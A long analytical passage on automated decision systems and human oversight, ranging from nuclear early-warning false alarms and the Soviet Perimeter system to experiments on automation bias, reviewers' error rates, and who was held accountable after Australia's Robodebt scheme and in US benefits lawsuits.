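The crew of the Vincennes mistakenly saw an attack because they expected one, while Petrov's expectations helped him because the attack on his screen was smaller than he thought a real one would be. A programmer could have written his reasoning into the software as a rule to disregard any attack of fewer than, say, 20 missiles. That rule would have worked in 1983, but an enemy who learned of it could have started a war by firing 19 missiles at the command posts. Petrov's judgment was harder to exploit in this way because he could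 change his mind.

### How likely is an alarm to be true?

Suppose that a nuclear attack comes on one day in a million, that the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. These numbers are invented. In a million days we would expect one attack, which the system will almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is true is therefore

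0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. A system that detected every attack would hardly improve this figure, because nearly all the alarms would still be false. It would help much more to reduce false alarms to one day in 10,000, which brings the chance to about 1 per cent.

This argument for ignoring alarms depends heavily on the first number. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be as high as one in a thousand, and an alarm from the same equipment would then have about a 50 per cent chance of being true. The table also shows the effect of adding a second sensor that is just as good as the first and whose errors are independent.

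| Chance of attack that day | Only one sensor, and it gives an alarm | Two sensors, and both give an alarm | Two sensors, and only one gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |

In the crisis row, the chance that an attack is real falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent if a second sensor detects nothing, which is why the radars mattered so much in all three alarms. But a radar that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only once any missiles should have come within its view, so a president determined to launch before impact has to spend several of the available minutes waiting.

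The sensors' errors also have to be independent. In June 1980 both SAC and the Pentagon saw missiles on their screens, but one faulty chip caused both displays. Petrov's system reported five launches, and if sunlight caused all five reports, the last four added almost no evidence to the first.

Nobody knows the chance of an attack on a given day, because no such attack has ever happened. Any figure, whether one in a million or one in a thousand, is a guess. The calculation also treats every alarm as a yes or no, but Petrov learned a good deal from the number of missiles reported.

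Knowing the probability of an attack is also not enough to decide what to do. If the chance is 1 per cent, starting the bombers' engines is sensible, but launching nuclear missiles would be mad, since in 99 cases out of 100 it would start a nuclear war when there was no attack. Even at 50 per cent the case for waiting is strong, because if the attack is real, the United States may lose its silos but can still retaliate from submarines.

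### The Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet leadership also worried that an American strike might kill the people who could order retaliation. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports that Soviet radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, but Pershing II missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight.

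The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". According to the National Security Archive, the system checked for conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If these conditions held, a few officers in a deep underground bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

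This account relies on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet weapons. No public Soviet operating instructions for Perimeter show exactly what the conditions were or what the officers were ordered to do once those conditions were met. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system still existed and was on duty, but he did not publish its rules.

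If Hoffman is right, Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because nothing would launch unless the officers acted. That puts it at level 5 on the scale of automation, with a human in the loop. But it would have been much harder for those officers to question the system's output than it was for Petrov. He could telephone his superiors and wait for the radars, whereas they would be acting because they could not reach their superiors, and they might have no other source of information. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

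### Does automatic retaliation make war less likely?

There are reasonable arguments for a system like Perimeter. An enemy who believes that killing a few leaders will prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first, but that reason disappears if retaliation will follow anyway. The system may also make leaders more patient. A Soviet leader who received Petrov's warning, and who knew that the missiles would be launched even if he died, could wait to see whether anything landed. Without such a system, he might have felt forced to launch on warning. Perimeter also required evidence of actual explosions, which is much less likely to arise by accident than a false satellite reading.

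A fully automatic version would be the most credible threat, since an attacker couldn't hope that the officers in the bunker would refuse to launch. But nobody would be there to notice a mistake. An earthquake and a communications failure on the same day, or a single accidental explosion, might satisfy a badly written rule. The designers could never test the system against a real nuclear war, and they would have to foresee every innocent way its conditions could be met.

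The threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, so it has already failed by the time the rule responds to a real one. Retaliation would then kill millions of people without bringing anyone back, and a person in the bunker might see this and refuse. Someone who cares only about deterrence will see that possibility as a weakness in the system, while for someone who thinks the threat should never be carried out, it is the best reason to keep the person there.

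The case for Perimeter is weaker still because the Soviet Union did not announce the system to the Americans it was supposed to deter. A threat deters only people who know about it, so Perimeter couldn't have discouraged an American president from attacking, though it could still have reassured Soviet leaders that they had time to wait.

A country can also assure retaliation without automating the decision if its weapons can survive an attack. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived. Building that many missiles to gain time would have been enormously expensive, but submarines, which are hard to find, can provide much the same assurance with far fewer. Submarines need a reliable way to receive orders,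 and someone still has to be alive to give them. A country can prepare for the loss of its leaders by naming successors and keeping them in different places, which leaves the decision with a person who can ask whether the attack really happened.

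## Can a human supervisor catch the system's errors?

Agencies and armed forces often answer worries about automation by promising that a person will check the output. This sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Petrov and the officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms had grounds for doubting their screens, but the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had very few. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how often people catch a system's mistakes, and under what conditions.

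### The work that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate the routine parts of a task because they can specify them. They leave the operator to handle the rare cases they couldn't foresee, watch the system, and take over if it fails. But people learn to handle rare cases by handling ordinary ones every day, so the operator's skill fades as her remaining work gets harder. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI systems, summarizes her as saying that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at.

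Suppose an official who used to assess 40 claims a day now receives only the two that the program can't classify. After a year she has lost her sense of what an ordinary bank statement looks like, and a colleague hired since the change never developed that sense. Australia's veterans' department took a similar risk when it gave claims to junior officers who used an expert system.

Practice might bring back a lost skill, but paying closer attention won't. An agency could have its officials decide some claims each week without the program, though this would use part of the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

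### Students in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning of it, as when an official overlooks a forged payslip because no fraud alert appeared. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it, or without checking that evidence. An official makes this error if she signs Ana Keller's refusal even though the bank statement in front of her labels the deposit "loan repayment".

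Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied these errors with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

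Half the students had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
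| Events missed, out of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed it when their instruments showed that it was wrong. Warning officials that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to help them notice one.

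Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid is useful if every event matters equally, but it does serious harm if those 12 are the events that could crash the aircraft. The published article's abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the total scores in Skitka's report.

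The participants were students with ten minutes of practice who faced no consequences for mistakes, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as flight crews. Professionals might do better, but they might also do worse because they spend years with systems that nearly always work.

### Training, company and responsibility

Attempts to reduce these errors have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the system didn't announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

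That difference may arise because a trained person who receives an instruction has something specific to check. When the system gives no warning, nothing prompts her to check, so she can avoid omission errors only by monitoring everything constantly, which is the work the aid was meant to take over. In a benefits office, training might therefore help officials question a recommended refusal but do little to help them find cases the program wrongly let through.

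Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. They tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Whichever group they were in, pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful people both feel responsible and check their instruments. If so, an agency can't produce the same care just by making officials sign for each decision.

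The pilots were also likely to remember seeing indications that they had expected but that never appeared, much as the crew of the Vincennes remembered a descending aircraft. An official may also sincerely believe that she compared the recommendation with the file when she did not, so her signature is weak evidence that she did.

### Nine countries and a class of cadets

More recent experiments use advice from an AI system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they next received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at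 random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate what AI can do, while people with more knowledge also understand its limits.

But changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right. The participants also did barely better than chance, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly in five untimed practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer, so the experiment mainly shows who is willing to take an algorithm's advice.

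*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring who catches errors. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

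The cadets did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right against 52 per cent for the public, but the gap in following wrong advice remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap. The comparison can't establish that, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes much more familiar.

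Kahn and colleagues classify about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the public's as the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. These figures are probably far too high. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, they received it in about 519 rounds, and the cadets' aversion rate is based on 516. That rate therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

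The cadets' result is encouraging, but they were not yet officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also couldn't test omission errors. About half of the AI's advice was wrong, which no army would accept in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. The cadets might therefore follow wrong advice from a system that had been right for months.

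### Social workers and judges

The best recent evidence about serving officials is more favourable, although it concerns a learned model. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, covering 4,681 cases and about 170 workers. Teams of about five decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

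Children whose cases came with a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall and didn't simply pick those with the highest scores. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old records and left more time to discuss what had changed. For instance, a family might have a high score because its records show a violent father, but the team can find out that he has since moved out.

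Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams made better choices with the score than the algorithm would have made alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide real cases by itself was neither legal nor practical.

It probably helped that the workers knew what data the score used and had information it lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. Discussing the cases in a group probably helped too. Two students watching the same simulated instruments did no better than one, but five social workers with different records open can each add information. A second reviewer may be useful mainly when she knows something that the first reviewer and the system don't.

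The tool also gave the workers a risk score rather than a decision to approve. An official whose screen already displays "refuse" has a different task, because she has to find a reason to overrule the system. The trial is strong evidence that officials can use a risk score well, but it doesn't show how many of a system's wrong decisions they would catch.

Studies of judges show how hard it is to measure whether a human supervisor catches errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes one trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while other studies found that people often overrode the AI. Neither result shows whether the judges caught errors, because a judge who agrees with the tool may have reached the same view independently, and one who overrides it may be replacing a good recommendation with a bad one. One study in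 the review did find that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

Overrides can also be unfair. The review cites research on sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac, in which a defendant's race, age and employment all helped predict when the judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. Being Black was associated with a longer sentence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe a related problem, "selective adherence", in which officials accept advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. Such an official would catch the system's errors for some claimants and let the same errors through for others.

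*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when intervening could have helped most.

### How fifty errors become forty-nine

Even a fairly good reviewer may hardly reduce the number of errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them. She corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. She also changes 2 per cent of the 950 right ones, which adds 19 errors. The total is now

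30 + 19 = 49.

After checking 1,000 decisions, she has reduced the number of errors by one.

There are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. This reviewer is 20 times as likely, changing 40 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of right ones. These rates are invented, but 40 per cent isn't unfairly low, since the students in Skitka's study resisted only about 35 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

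The result depends heavily on how good the system is to begin with:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same reviewer who is very useful with a bad system does harm with a good one. In practice, once she learned that the system was usually right, she would probably change fewer of its right decisions but also look less carefully and correct fewer of its wrong ones.

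Choosing which decisions the reviewer sees can also improve the result. Suppose an automatic check picks out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 40 of the 50 errors. At the same rates as before, she corrects 16 errors and adds about one, leaving 35. This is a much larger net reduction than when she reviewed all 1,000 decisions, with a tenth of the work.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system that flags possible errors in American food assistance for staff to review before payment. The simulation assumes that a reviewer who sees a real error corrects it 80 per cent of the time. If the reviewer of all 1,000 decisions corrected errors at that rate, 29 would remain instead of 49. Nobody measured this rate, so the study also tests other values.

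The automatic check also mustn't miss the same errors as the system. If it uses the same list of deposits as the benefits program, Keller's income of 1,500 euros will look normal and the check won't flag her case.

An error count can also hide how serious the errors are. The 20 errors that the reviewer corrects might be refusals that would have left people unable to pay their rent, while the 19 she adds are small overpayments. Her work would then be well worth her salary, even though it reduces the total by only one. An agency that cares most about wrongful refusals could have her review only refusals and overturn those she thinks are wrong. She would still make mistakes, but none would take a benefit from anyone the system had approved.

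### Disagreeing with the system at work

An official may find it harder to reject the system's advice than participants in an experiment, who can usually do so without consequences. She may have other claims waiting and a manager who wants to know why she disagreed.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. It applies rules that people have written from the law, and legal experts check those rules. The city's public register of algorithms stresses that Avola decides nothing automatically and that the caseworker has the final say.

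The researchers held interviews and workshops with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. A legal adviser from one of these groups pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers might be short of time, and if they departed from Avola's recommendation, they might have to justify it in a report that quality-control staff would examine. They would avoid this extra work by following the recommendation.

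Only one outsider raised this concern. The study didn't include caseworkers or measure how often they disagree with Avola, so the problem may be small. It is also reasonable to ask caseworkers to explain their disagreement, since one might override a correct refusal as a favor to a friend. But they don't have to explain why they agree. The city could correct this by also examining a sample of the cases in which the caseworker agreed.

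A rule-based tool may be especially hard to challenge. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may think Avola simply "implements the law" and so can't have the faults of a system that learns from data. But a correct rule still gives the wrong answer if, for example, the city's record of who lives at an address is out of date. The caseworker has to notice such errors herself, and she has less reason to look for them if she believes the tool just applies the law.

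The city couldn't say how often any of this happened. Its own assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights included a question about which error measures were used. The answer was that errors occur, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a number, nobody can tell whether the caseworkers' reviews remove more errors than they add.

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services, mostly about tools that generate text. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary contained something completely different, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read the summary. She presumably knew enough about the case to recognise the mistake. A manager who saw only the summary would have had nothing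 to compare it with.

Interviewees also described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing an AI system lack the authority or the ability to act. Australia's aged-care assessors, who had the ability, lost the authority when the government stopped letting them override the system.

### Can a promise of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Such rules assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, which they often can't. But requiring a person to check each decision lets an agency present a flawed system as safe. The agency may then introduce a system it could never have defended if the computer had openly made the decisions, and officials may get the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. *Cybernetic and Epistemic*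 cites him for the view that these policies work as rubber stamps in practice.

The Dutch register is a mild example. Its reassurance about caseworkers may be justified, but the register doesn't show residents how much time caseworkers have or how often they disagree with Avola.

The usual reply is that oversight fails when agencies do it badly. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits for two advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that an agency should first consider whether an algorithm is suitable at all. If it is, its overseers need the power to overturn its decisions, enough time to examine them, relevant information they can understand, and proper training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar list and adds that overriding the system shouldn't damage the careers of officials who are judged by how many cases they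 complete. It also recommends that training include cases the system is known to get wrong.

Each of these conditions deals with a specific failure. To correct Keller's case, an official would need the full bank statement, time to telephone her and the power to change the result. The child protection teams met most of these conditions and used the algorithm well.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that existing research doesn't show which methods of oversight work in benefits offices or what the training should contain. They still say that human oversight improves outcomes and makes harm less likely, citing Green's paper, although his main argument counts against this.

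In experimental research by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. However, people dislike working this way and prefer to see the recommendation at once. It also takes longer, because the official has to assess the whole claim herself. An agency might do this for a random sample of claims, which would give officials the regular practice that Bainbridge thought they needed and show how often their decisions differ from the program's.

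Green and his critics agree that an official with no time or authority is useless as a safeguard. They differ mainly over whether agencies can be expected to give officials the time and authority they need. An agency that automates to save staff time has a reason not to, because proper review uses up some of the time saved.

An agency that claims its oversight works could test it by adding cases to the ordinary queue, some with known errors and some known to be correct, and counting how many of each the officials change. If they corrected 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and changed 2 per cent of the right ones, the agency would learn that the review was achieving almost nothing. It could then give the officials more time, better information or fewer cases, and run the test again.

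## Who answers for a wrong automated decision?

Suppose Ana Keller finally shows that the 400 euros was a loan repayment, and the agency pays her. She still wants to know who was at fault. No official saw her file before the refusal went out. The programmer coded a deposit rule that somebody else had asked for, and that person may have moved to another job. Almost everyone who contributes to an automated decision can point to someone else:

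| Candidate | Part in the decision | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Passed the law and let a computer apply it | The agency that chose how to automate it |
| Minister | Approved the scheme | The officials who advised that it was lawful |
| Agency | Ran the system | The minister who wanted savings, or the vendor |
| Vendor | Supplied the software | The agency that wrote the specification |
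| Programmer | Put the rules into code | The policy staff and lawyers who approved them |
| Front-line official | Entered the facts or signed the result | The software she couldn't overrule |
| Commander | Deployed the weapon and chose its mode | The designers who set its criteria |
| Operator | Fired, or failed to stop the system | The training and the screen |

Most of these excuses are partly true. A programmer usually has to follow the specification, and an operator with a minute to decide has to rely on the screen.

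The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems to have caused it. Before Australia's unlawful payment cancellations, for example, policy staff and lawyers each assumed the other group understood how the new law and the old software would work together.

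Nissenbaum also criticised the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Patriot's clock error was a bug, but the Army knew about it before the attack on Dhahran. A related barrier to accountability is blaming the computer, as when a 46-cent chip was blamed for NORAD's false alarms in June 1980.

Her remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where people claim property rights in software but deny responsibility for what it does. Idaho, for instance, used a formula to set disabled people's care budgets and called it a trade secret.

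Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software producers, meaning they would pay for the harm their software causes even if nobody could prove they had been careless. But she distinguished liability from accountability. Keller could receive compensation from an agency without an explanation of what went wrong, or the reverse.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argue that nobody may be to blame for what certain machines do. We hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know roughly what it would do and had some control over it. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of their actions.

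Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Its programmers can reply that they warned the army it might choose the wrong targets. Its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

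One reply is that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk, as he would be for firing inaccurate artillery near a village. Sparrow thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair the more autonomous the weapon was.

Neither argument seems to apply to rule-based systems. Enqvist (2023), in *Striking the Balance*, a study of automation in Swedish social security, points out that these systems change only when a person changes them and always produce the same output from the same input. Sweden's general child allowance has been fully automated since 1979. It is a fixed sum for every child under 16, so if the computer pays the wrong person, the error must be in a rule or a fact that someone supplied.

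Matthias's responsibility gap requires behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. A large set of rules can surprise the people who wrote it, but an agency can usually run test cases through the rules before using them on the public. If it doesn't, the failure is ordinary carelessness by whoever was in charge of testing.

However, finding out who wrote a rule may not identify who was at fault. Whoever first wrote Australia's income-averaging rule, for limited use, may have done nothing wrong. The harm came from people who later applied it on a huge scale, and they may not have written any code. The programmers could have known exactly what the software did without knowing that it was unlawful. Government lawyers had doubts, but these never reached Cabinet, which could have rejected the proposal.

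For rule-based systems, the gap mostly becomes a problem of many hands, in which some people had the knowledge needed to prevent the harm and others had the power. The harm can still be far larger than the fault of any one person who contributed to it. Four people who each fail to ask one question can ruin thousands of families, and no punishment that fits one unasked question will seem adequate to those families. Robodebt was partly like this. According to SBS's *News in Brief*, the inquiry into its officials found a chain of individual failures for which no single person was wholly to blame. But some of the individual faults were serious.

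### Personal consequences after Robodebt

In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme delivered its report with a sealed chapter that recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. Parts of the report went to the federal police, the public service commission, the anti-corruption commission and the law society of the Australian Capital Territory, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023).

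The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 people and found in September 2024 that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct, 97 times in all. It named only two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell's breaches included causing averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew or should have known the resulting debts might be inaccurate. Renée Leon misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019 and was too slow to stop averaging after the Solicitor-General advised on it. The commission did not uphold allegations that Campbell had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice.

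Neither woman could be sanctioned, because both had left the public service, as had six of the other ten. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who remained, but one retired first, apparently leaving three to penalise. For five years, the former officials must disclose the findings if asked when they seek government work. At first, it was unclear whether the law allowed an inquiry into former department heads, and Parliament had to amend it in August 2024 while the inquiry was under way, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*.

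The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) initially refused to investigate the six people referred to it. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that it refused partly because it couldn't impose sanctions. The Australian Government announced that the official who oversees the NACC had recommended that somebody else make the decision again. An investigation began in April 2025.

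According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corruption. They included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the social services minister who later became prime minister.

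The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it didn't have enough admissible evidence. Key admissions made during its investigation helped the public learn what the two had done, but criminal courts can't use them. An inquiry may have to give up some chance of punishing people to learn what they did. The welfare council ACOSS (2026) predicted the outcome would be "devastating" for the people Robodebt had harmed.

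Morrison responded that ministers must be able to rely on their departments. He said he had followed the advice and it was wrong, AAP reported. Campbell had earlier called herself a "scapegoat", according to ACS. Morrison's defence has some force, since the NACC found that an official had misled others while the proposal was being drafted. But the NACC was deciding whether Morrison had been corrupt, and a minister who honestly believes bad advice may still have failed to ask how a computer could suddenly do more than 40 years' worth of reviews.

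Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that all the investigations recommended in the sealed chapter were complete. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, described a staff member's allegation that the agency mistreated her because she took part in the Royal Commission.

### Who pays?

The government, and therefore taxpayers, has borne nearly all the financial cost of Robodebt. Besides refunding the debts, the government paid about A$112 million in 2022 to settle a class action. According to SBS, that settlement didn't take account of information the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, worth another A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for it, so the average payment would be A$3,800. According to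 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

In 2015, people sued Michigan's unemployment agency over fraud accusations its computer had generated against them. The state fought the case, known as *Bauserman*, for years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes someone's property. The state then settled for $20 million.

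In a second Michigan case, *Cahoo*, the claimants sued individual officials and contractors that had worked on the system, including the software companies SAS and FAST Enterprises. Officials in the United States often have immunity from such suits unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused at an early stage to dismiss the due process claim against the officials on this ground. The ruling let the claim proceed without establishing that any official was at fault, and officials can raise immunity again once both sides have produced their evidence.

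A vendor may be answerable to the agency but not to claimants. Indiana sued IBM over a failed welfare system and won $78 million, but the money went to the state. A family that lost food assistance because of a missing document had no contract with IBM to enforce.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators of highly automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on the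 pilots' mistakes.

The shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 fits her description fairly well. The investigation blamed the crew and not the Aegis system, despite its awkward displays. But the crew was hardly punished. The defense secretary withdrew the only censure, and the Navy later decorated Captain Rogers for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

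The officer facing a reprimand after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 was close to the event and easy to identify, while the people who had approved the training or devised the standby arrangement were harder to connect to a particular death. The officer did make a mistake, and never blaming operators would be as unfair as always blaming them.

Robodebt is a partial counterexample to Elish's argument. The inquiries named senior officials, and the Australian Public Service Commission acknowledged that front-line staff had raised proper concerns but no one had listened. But for the first few years, the blame fell largely on the recipients, whom the department treated as having failed to report their income. Michigan's computer system similarly classified recipients there as frauds. When an agency removes the official from a decision, the nearest human left to blame may be the person the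 decision is about.

### Why a reason isn't enough

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, explained in *Technological Due Process* (2008) why ordinary legal protections can miss errors in software. American agencies generally publish a draft and invite comments before making a rule, and give a person notice and a chance to be heard before taking away her benefit. A programmer who misreads the law in effect makes a new rule for everyone, but nobody publishes a draft of it, and the public sees only thousands of separate refusals. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had put in more than 900 incorrect rules.

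An appeal can correct one of those refusals without changing the code. Similarly, Australian officials obeyed the tribunal in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Citron wanted agencies to record which rules the computer applied in each case, and to publish and test their code. She also thought officers who hear appeals should have to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer.

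American courts already require notices that claimants can understand. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for government agencies, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) cite a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that a hearing must suit the abilities and circumstances of the people it is for. They conclude that a notice should give enough detail to show a claimant how the agency reached its decision and what she would need to prove. They also recommend that agencies keep records of each version of their software so that they can reproduce a challenged decision.

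Giving reasons for a decision is of limited use if the rules are secret. Keller's letter might say that her income of 1,500 euros exceeds the ceiling of 1,200. She replies that her income was 1,100. An official checks the record, finds 1,500 in the income field and rejects her appeal. The program counts every deposit as income, so the stated reason was accurate by that definition. Keller can't challenge the definition until she learns what it includes.

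The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, shows why access to the rules can matter. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and around 2012 many of them received notices that their budgets would fall, with no explanation. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the formula, the state refused, saying it was a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose it.

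Experts for the claimants could then examine how the state had built the formula. The state had based the weights on past records but had thrown out about two-thirds of them because they contained errors or made no sense. No claimant could have found this flaw by checking her own answers, since they might all have been correct. In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget method was arbitrary and violated due process.

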